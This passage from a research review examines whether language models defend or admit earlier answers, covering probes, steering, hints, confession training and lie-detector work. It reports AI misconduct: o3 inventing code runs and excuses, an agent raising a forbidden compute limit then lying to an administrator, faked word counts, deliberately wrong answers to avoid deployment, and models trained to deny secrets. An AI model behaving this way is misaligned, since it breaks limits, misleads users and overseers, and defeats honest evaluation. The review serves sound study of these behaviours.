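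Gemini and GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing when asked to recognize their own work on software tasks. Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of its own work that a model claims and the share of other models' work that it disowns. Guessing gives 50%. Across four wordings of the question, Gemini scored between 46% and 57%, and GPT-5.2 between 41% and 58%. When models can't tell who wrote a text, they may judge by its quality instead. Lindsey describes an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues in which models, asked to pick out their own answers, chose whichever they considered best.

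That finding fits both explanations, since a model that says the best answer is probably its own could be inferring authorship from quality or favoring itself. Asking the model whether another named model wrote the work could separate the two. A model that attributed successes to a strong competitor just as readily would be judging by quality, while one that reserved them for itself would be showing a self-serving bias.

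Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work, which is hard to explain as vanity. Its behavior also varied greatly with the wording of the question. When asked simply who had generated the messages, it had a balanced accuracy of 54%, about what a model would get by disowning everything. When the question included an explanation of how someone might insert text and which signs to look for, its balanced accuracy rose to 86%. To reach this score, it must have claimed at least 73% of its own work.

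Even if models had a self-serving bias, it would not explain why they defend their errors. A model biased toward taking credit for good work and avoiding blame for bad work could disown an error, at least when someone gave it the chance.

### Choice blindness in people

Psychologists have also attributed to people answers they did not give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked for reasons for the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice "choice blindness". When people missed a swap, many confidently gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. In a later experiment that reversed people's stated moral opinions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite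 of what they had originally said.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a task that AI developers pay people to do. Each of 50 participants made 20 choices. For four of these, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps.

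The justifications give a more complicated picture. Language models sorted them by which reply they seemed to describe, and Wu checked the results:

| Justification after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply for its accurate claim about brightness in the night sky. More than a third still fitted the original choice, so people seem to have kept some memory of it even when they did not object. Many of the others were comments like "good response", which would suit either reply.

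### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu then ran a similar test on 15 models from eight developers, using 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked the reply it preferred and gave its reasons. The user then misstated this choice, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the context.

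Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 first called one reply unhelpful and repetitive. After the user falsely said that the model had preferred this reply, DeepSeek-V3 praised it for directly addressing the request and criticized the other for going off on a tangent. However, the model caught 99 of 100 false statements in the pilot.

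The human participants had to rely on memory, whereas the models could read what they had written. A model that accepts the false statement overlooks or overrides that record. It may also be deferring to the user, whose question assumes the false statement is true and asks only for reasons. "Blindness" is therefore a questionable name for the models' behaviour.

To see how much the written reasons mattered, Wu repeated the test but had the models give only the letter of their choice in the first turn. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest reported increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every false statement.

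Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by matching it against their earlier text, not by monitoring their own choices. But a model without hidden notes has no other record to monitor, and even a single letter states the choice plainly. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the amount of text matters. On the conditioning account, a paragraph in favour of B makes a later paragraph in favour of A much less likely, while a bare "B" makes it only slightly less likely. The motive account can also explain the difference, since reversing a position may be more embarrassing after giving reasons for it.

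Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak, which Wu defined as disagreeing with a human rater's choice. This definition doesn't measure how strongly the model held the preference. If it did, the result would fit the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 was easier to sway on questions it answered less consistently.

Social pressure had a far larger effect. In this condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested this way without procedural errors, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. Most of these models had rejected a false account of their choice, but they changed the choice when the user disagreed with it.

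A model can thus keep track of what it chose without sticking to it. Any tendency these models had to stay consistent was much weaker than their tendency to agree with the user. Giving way was sometimes reasonable, though. Many of the pairs were close, and the researchers who compiled the original dataset agreed with its human raters only about 63% of the time. A user's stated preference is also relevant to which reply would serve users better.

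Wang and colleagues' planted turns are closer to the experiments on people, because they replace the original answer instead of only misreporting it. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% of them, the same share of swaps that Wu's participants noticed. The equal rates are a coincidence, since Claude was asked directly about tampering and the participants had to notice it by themselves. Claude also followed the planted preference in its final answer about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, in a later study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, false feedback about which face people had chosen influenced how they chose between the same faces afterward.

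## Reasoning written to support an answer already fixed

Having a model reason before it answers should stop it from defending a premature answer, unless it has already fixed one internally. In post-hoc reasoning, a model fixes its answer first and then writes reasoning that seems to lead to it. Readers can't detect this from the order of the text, because the reasoning still comes before the answer.

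Researchers use probes and steering to look for reasoning written to support an answer already fixed. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the final answer, from a model's internal states. In steering, researchers push those states in a chosen direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both tools on five small chat models from Google and Alibaba. The models answered two-choice questions from four tasks: judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement fitted clues about the order of three objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and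 the researchers recorded the model's state at the colon, before the model had written anything.

To build the probe, they took 500 questions per task and calculated a direction:

w = average state before a final "yes" − average state before a final "no"

They then measured how closely the states for 500 new questions pointed in this direction. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a question the model went on to answer "yes" scored higher than one it answered "no". Guessing would give 0.5.

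| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Order puzzles | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probes did worst on the order puzzles, where reasoning helps most. Gemma 2 9B solved 65% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90% when it could reason, compared with 87% and 88% for anachronisms. The models therefore seem to work out at least part of the answer to the puzzles while writing. But the pattern does not hold across models, since Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the puzzles and also had the best probe score on them.

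Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

In the games with secret numbers, models had no fixed choice until one appeared in the text. The options in those games were arbitrary, but here the question favours a particular answer, which the model can often work out while reading. The conditioning account describes reasons that fit an answer already in the context, so it needs a small extension to cover cases where the answer has not yet been written. People who write out their reasoning often already know their conclusion, so a model that predicts such text well may work out the likely conclusion in advance.

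### Steering toward the wrong answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's state at every token the model wrote:

edited state = x + α × w

Here x is the original state and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α pushing toward "no". The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it toward the wrong answer. This steering changed more answers than a random push of the same size for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes changed about half of the answers, as expected if they reduced a model to guessing.

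The written reasoning changed too. A model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but when steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, the invention of a false premise from which the steered answer follows. In the other pattern, non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest.

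GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering had produced. In a random sample of 200 cases, it found:

| Reasoning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows (confabulation) | 47 | 23.5% |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow (non-entailment) | 40 | 20% |
| False premise, and conclusion does not follow | 108 | 54% |
| No fault found | 5 | 2.5% |

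When GPT-5-mini classified the same cases again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. The answers in all of these cases were wrong, so the reasoning almost had to contain a fault, and the shares don't show how common such faults are in ordinary use. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the researchers steered harder, which suggests strong steering partly disrupted the models' ability to reason.

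Cox and colleagues argue that in cases of non-entailment, the answer changes without help from the written reasoning. But they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly, as they acknowledge. Confabulation is ambiguous too. They think w represents general concepts such as "plausible" or "impossible", not the answer itself. A constant push toward "plausible" could make a false sentence about Messi seem acceptable, and the model would then derive its answer from that sentence rather than invent the sentence to support the answer.

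The method also barely worked on gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model. The probe predicted the model's answers well only for anachronisms, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did.

### Decisions to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, in response to a request. On two sets of requests, a probe predicted each model's decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

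In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. When steered toward using a tool, it wrote the same thing, but then wrote that the request must be about volume, and it set the volume to 100.

Two other language models acted as judges and compared the reasoning with and without steering. Across the cases on which both judges agreed, steering produced 161 new tool calls. In 108 of these, the model supported the call mainly with invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering prevented a tool call, the judges attributed only four of 88 cases to invention. In most of the others, the model deliberated for longer or wavered.

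This difference suggests that many of the inventions may reflect what the action requires rather than a tendency to justify it. A tool call needs specific settings, so a model steered into making one has to supply them, whereas a model that declines only needs doubts.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can predict an answer that the model has not yet decided on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded its state just before it first named a wrong one. One probe used this state to identify the candidate the model was about to name, and was right in 97% of cases. Another, trained to predict the final answer, was right in only 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. Researchers might therefore mistake a probe's detection of the next word for evidence of a decision when that word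 is also the final answer.

The result reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions. The probe predicted the model's final answer more easily than the next option it would mention, even before the model had mentioned any. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer in 80% of cases and the correct one in 12%, so it was not simply identifying the correct answer. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference explained the reversal.

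Their objection applies less to Cox and colleagues, whose probe read the model's state before the reasoning began, when the model wasn't about to name an answer. But even an accurate prediction at that point could reflect an initial leaning that the model might still revise.

### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, put a suggested answer in the prompt instead of steering. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once with a hint for each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the "correct choice", or an earlier assistant message that gave the suggested answer.

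The researchers called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite a different hint, and "aligned" if the hint matched its original answer. In one science question, a model chose A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning for B did not mention the tag.

The assistant message caused the most switches and the tag caused the fewest. A drive to be consistent would predict a strong effect from the assistant message. But in that version the user also asked the model to "explain your reasoning", which suggests that the answer is already settled, whereas the instruction in the other versions was to think step by step.

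To study reasoning that conceals its source, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded replies that mentioned the expert or the tag. They then trained probes for two tasks:

- Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option. Averaged over hint types or question sets, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82.
- Among replies that ended with the hinted option, a probe distinguished those in which the hint had changed the answer from those in which the model would have chosen that option anyway. A probe that read the state before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the full reasoning. A probe that read the state after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

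The early probes may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint. Hints presumably change a model's answer more often when the model is uncertain, so probes that detect only uncertainty would still predict many of the switches. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features cause the switch.

They also tracked whether a probe could detect which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model preparing to write the hinted letter could explain part of the rise, but not all of it, because probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had chosen another option.

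A misleading suggestion can affect the answer without affecting the reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classifies 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where models gave in to a claim attributed to an authority or a majority. In 35% of the cases involving factual questions, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion but the final answer followed the suggestion. In 82% of the cases involving moral questions, the suggestion distorted the reasoning itself. Only the second pattern looks like rationalization, because in the first the model adopted the suggested answer without arguing for it.

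### How the strength of the first belief matters

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first recorded the probability each model gave to each option when it answered without reasoning. They then measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities divided by the maximum possible entropy. This score is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it finds all options equally likely. With five options, a model that gives one of them 90% and splits the rest evenly scores about 0.29.

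The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model was more certain, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on the option it supported and included less about why the others were wrong. It was also more likely to keep its first answer, right or wrong. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71% to 69% but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34%.

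Easy questions could explain part of this, since they make a model confident and need little explanation. In a more direct test, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning by another that supported a different option from its own first answer. The table shows how often the reader adopted the option that the reasoning supported:

| Questions | Reader | Strong first belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
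| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

An ideal reasoner would also be harder to persuade when it was more confident, as Bayes' rule requires. Evidence of bias would have to show that the models resisted more than their accuracy justified. The table reports only how often they followed the reasoning, not whether they were right to follow it.

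A model's strong first belief can be wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. Of 210 replies, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving, although the car has to be at the car wash. Reasoning before answering helped very little.

Jo also used a language model trained to describe another model's internal states. Given the states from shortly before the recommendation, it described 15 of 22 replies as heading for "walk", including five of the six that ended up recommending driving. For unrelated text, it chose "walk" in 4 of 23 cases. The samples are small, and the tool's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. It recognized 11 of 16 "walk" answers when the question named both options, but only two when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

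Evidence that an answer came first does not by itself show that the answer produced the reasons. The car-wash replies look like a defence of a foregone conclusion, but the early answer and the reasons may both come from the same oversight. A model that treats the question as being about short trips will lean toward walking and then write about exercise and weather, even if the early leaning does not influence what it writes.

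### Whether to call it motivated reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, define motivated reasoning as working toward an outcome the reasoner wants. The definition comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning to reach an accurate conclusion from reasoning to reach a particular one.

The experiments with hints and steering show that the conclusion shaped the model's reasons, but not that the model wanted that conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at each option, and models argued for options they had not chosen without a hint. A desire for one particular option can't explain this, though a desire to agree with the expert might. In the steering experiments, the researchers imposed the conclusion on the model.

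It can also be reasonable to settle on a correct answer early and add the reasons later. A teacher who knows that a number is prime may still write out the proof for a student. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on fairly easy questions that mainly required recall and on graduate-level science questions. On the easy questions, probes could predict the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the probes and from the text at about the same rate. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

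Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after reaching its final answer. These tokens may be wasteful, but they are misleading only if a reader thinks they show how the model reached its answer.

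A test of motive has to change what the reasoner is trying to achieve. Researchers do this with people by, for example, telling them they will have to justify their party affiliation, which moves their opinions toward their party's position. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four such political studies with ten models, and no model's responses closely followed the human pattern. This is only weak evidence against motives in models, because the researchers gave the models no party to be loyal to.

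Howe and Carroll came closer to giving a model a goal. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for recommending either risky or safe options, then instructed it to do the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly reinterpreted its instructions to fit the rewarded choice. The training evidently gave it a preference that biased its reasoning, but the preference was for a type of outcome, not for agreeing with its own earlier answers.

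To show that a model is motivated to stay consistent, researchers would have to hold its confidence in its first answer constant and vary only what it stands to gain from keeping that answer. They could choose questions on which the model is equally confident and, for half of them, tell it that someone will check whether its answers agree. If its reasoning became more one-sided only with that warning, confidence could not be the cause. The model could still be imitating people, who also write more defensively under scrutiny.

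Researchers could also remove the model's reasons and see whether it produces new ones for the same conclusion. Cox and colleagues ran a similar test without steering. They made small changes to the reasoning behind correct answers so that it pointed to the wrong answer, then let the model conclude. On anachronisms, the five models abandoned their correct answers in 52% to 78% of cases, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. On social acceptability, where the probes did equally well, the models abandoned their correct answers in only 10% to 38% of cases. A model will therefore not necessarily keep an answer that a probe can predict in advance.

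## Defending or retracting a false claim when questioned

In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (April 2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the AI research nonprofit Transluce described an extreme case of a model defending a false claim. They tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without tools, so it could not run code, but it often claimed that it had. In 71 conversations it said it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and it invented further details when users asked about this.

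In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then challenged the number it gave. o3 replied that it had overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have tested the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and showed the supposed output. But the number is divisible by 3. Faced with this, o3 said it had made a typing error. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch, and that it could not recover the number because it had already closed the program.

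So o3 retracted the number but stood by its account of how it had found it. Divisibility by 3 shows only that the number was wrong, and a typing error is consistent with everything else in the conversation. GPT-4 defended its answer about 9677 with a single false factorization, whereas o3 made a new false claim almost every time the user asked a question.

The researchers had people and AI agents hold more than 1,000 conversations with o3, then searched the transcripts with Docent, Transluce's software for finding unusual behavior. They counted 352 cases in which o3 gave detailed false justifications for code it claimed to have run. Because the search aimed to draw out odd behavior, this count is weak evidence of how often o3 did this in ordinary use.

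### Why o3 may have invented its actions

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes for models' false claims to have used code. Some could affect any chatbot, such as a habit of agreeing with users, or being trained with tools and then tested without them. Others are specific to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which made these false claims more often than its GPT models did. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers may encourage the o-series models to guess, and pretending to run code may also have helped them with some training problems.

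The remaining suggestion is that o3 lacked context. OpenAI's software removed o3's reasoning between turns, so when the user asked how it had found the number, the model had no record of its method. It could admit this or make up a plausible method. A person who supplies a large prime has probably used a computer, so a model that predicts human text will tend to mention one. The conditioning account explains well why o3 first invented a method, but it explains the excuses less well, because an apology would also have been a plausible reply once the user had found the error.

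Even before anyone questions it, a model can report an action that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares 13 models that had tools. The rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small model based on Llama. Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same reply. The test software accepted the final answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the result the model expected. The rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with another interface.

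A missing record is a weaker explanation for a case in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. The safety organization Apollo Research gave an agent 100 credits of computing power, too few for its task, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent replied that it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation of how the experiment had succeeded. Apollo had strongly pushed the agent to pursue its goal. The agent may have lied to serve that goal or to hide that it had broken a rule, and neither motive requires a wish to be consistent with earlier statements.

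### What newer models say after an error

More recent models often admit errors readily. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a boy of 17, which by a woman of 28 and which by a man of 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and most models usually attributed it to one of the adults. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

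Lee searched the explanations for phrases in which the model blamed the text or the setup, or stood by its reasoning, and found them in only four. Lee also counted explanations that used a form of the word "stereotype". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models were not told where the answers came from.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations | Blamed something external | Mentioned stereotypes |
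|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 96 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 52 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 114 | 1 | 16 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 113 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 114 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 114 | 3 | 68 |

In many of the 603 sessions, the model had made no mistake and so had nothing to excuse. But DeepSeek V4 was usually wrong and still blamed something external in only three of 114 explanations. The search could have missed excuses that were worded differently. Lee also made it easy to admit a mistake by stating the correct answers as facts in the question, whereas the user in the prime number conversation kept asking o3 for more support.

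DeepSeek V4 seemed the most self-critical, mentioning stereotypes in 68 explanations and beginning 108 of them by thanking the user. Yet it was the least accurate model and the most confident, which shows that a model can describe a bias fluently without being less prone to it. This doesn't show that it failed to learn from its mistakes, because each session started afresh and Lee never repeated the task after revealing the answers.

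*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a more elaborate admission. In September 2026, Sánchez was using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare a paper testing how well AI agents, including Fable 5, find evidence in large document collections. The model presented accurate tables of results but made three unsupported claims. It misdescribed what one of the programs did, said the paper had no test of questions requiring many linked look-ups, and predicted reviewers' criticisms from a study design it had not checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the files instead of trusting the model's assurances.

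Claude then listed all three fabrications and told Sánchez, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It also said that it had invented the statements to sound complete, not misremembered them. Sánchez could check the files to confirm that the claims were false, but could not confirm why the model had made them. The model's explanation may be right, or it may only be what a contrite assistant would plausibly write. We also can't judge from a single incident how often Fable 5 admits its fabrications.

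In both studies, someone had established the truth before the model admitted anything. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely retract wrong answers without such help. Whether a model retracts depends partly on whether it internally represents the answer as correct. Steering this representation changed how often models retracted, and the same mechanism operated in models with further training. A failure to retract may therefore reflect a mistaken belief. Giving way isn't always a sign of honesty, since models also overreact to contrary advice when their first answer was right.

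### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failures without anyone pointing them out. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, a separate report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

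A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. The score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its hidden reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", even where the count was wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to follow the instruction, contradicting the false counts in its earlier text.

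Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That total includes cases in which it behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This fits the finding that models keep answers they internally represent as correct.

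OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it with false counts, so the grader became worse at spotting bad answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly 10% of the time but can trick the grader 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, however, the model can point to the code that cheats, which the grader can easily check. If a denial would fool the grader half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward as long as the grader accepts a true admission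 more than half the time.

The separation of the two rewards matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has already earned a reward of 1 by cheating, that a denial earns the confession reward (also 1) half the time, and that an admission earns it 90% of the time:

| What the model does | Reward for the answer | Expected reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies cheating | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
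| Admits cheating and keeps the first reward | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Admits cheating and loses the first reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under OpenAI's rules, admitting a false claim earns more reward than denying it. If admitting it also made the model lose its first reward, denying would earn more. The same training method could produce a model that admits a false claim or one that keeps defending it, depending only on how developers combine the rewards.

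The argument depends on lies being harder to get past the grader than the truth. This may not hold when a flaw is so subtle that the grader can't tell whether a model's claim that nothing is wrong is true. Confessions also report bad behavior but don't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Barak and colleagues add that a model might report honestly on what it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

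A later comparison looked at the same kind of report before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to admit breaking an instruction, where it might previously have said it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

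### Training models to deny

Training can also make models deny what they know. To test lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. In one design, the model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. It used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, then told the user it had no information.

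To create each version, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and how to respond to questions about it. In this design, the instructions told the model to keep denying that it knew the secret, even if the user pressed it. The researchers collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions written for the purpose and to ordinary trivia questions, edited the replies for consistency, and then trained the model on them without the instructions.

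In these experiments, researchers changed the training and observed the effect, so the results are better evidence that training matters than a comparison of o3 with Claude Fable 5. Those two models differ in much more than their willingness to confess, and their users asked them different questions. Some of what training teaches also carries over to other situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals.

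### Confessing to things that never happened

A model may also confess to something it has not done. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, about four traits, such as inventing academic citations, that other researchers had trained into versions of the model. Llama admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of questions.

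In another set of questions, Llama answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret objective, although it had been given neither. The difference seems to come from the wording rather than from any self-knowledge. Language models commonly invent citations on occasion, so some admissions of doing so may be closer to the truth than the label "false confession" suggests, but this does not explain the admission of a hidden objective.

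*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested more broadly whether models' statements about themselves are informative. The researchers asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with the models' behavior in nine sets of tests. When the models were given only a description of the situations, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But when the researchers asked the models about capable AI agents in general, the answers predicted the models' own behavior about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

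The models did treat themselves differently when predicting harmful behaviors, giving rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This could reflect a motive to look good, or training that teaches models to describe themselves as safe. Either way, the bias concerns what kind of agent the model appears to be, not whether it stands by a particular claim.

Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions, whereas a model explaining a past answer may have better information, because the answer is in its context. Even so, the false confessions and DeepSeek V4's self-criticism make it hard to treat a fluent confession as evidence of remorse, just as it is hard to treat o3's fluent excuses as evidence of pride. In both cases the model is writing the kind of text that its training and the question make likely.

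### Whether a trained response can still be a motive

People's defensiveness also depends on training and incentives. A child whose parents punish every admitted mistake may learn to deny mistakes, and employers who want staff to report accidents often promise not to punish those who do. Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. A person who confesses more readily on such terms may still have had a motive to protect their reputation. So training can change how models respond to questions without refuting the motive account.

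The comparison with incentives is imperfect, though. A person weighs a promise of immunity against things they already want, whereas the rewards in training change the model's parameters, and the model gets no reward for confessing once training is over. Training is therefore more like upbringing than a bribe. But upbringing can create real motives, and Howe and Carroll's experiment suggests that rewards can give a model a lasting preference that biases its reasoning.

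The confession results do count against a strong, general drive to stand by earlier statements. The trained model contradicted its own answer while that answer was still in its context. A defender of the motive account could say that the training had weakened the drive, or that the model wanted to satisfy whoever was judging it, and honesty now achieved that. The second reply replaces a motive for consistency with a motive to please. It would explain why the same model deceives one grader and confesses to another, but not why it would care whether its statements agree.

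Barak and colleagues ask whether models' confessions are more accurate for their own transcripts than for transcripts written by another model. Better access to its own internal states would make a model more accurate about its own work, while a motive to protect itself would make it less willing to admit faults there. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the transcript the same and changing only whether the request for a report says the model or another model wrote it. If the model admitted fewer faults when told the transcript was its own, knowledge could not explain the difference, because the evidence was the same in both cases. The cause could be a motive to protect itself or imitation of defensive people.

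## Cognitive dissonance experiments on people and on models

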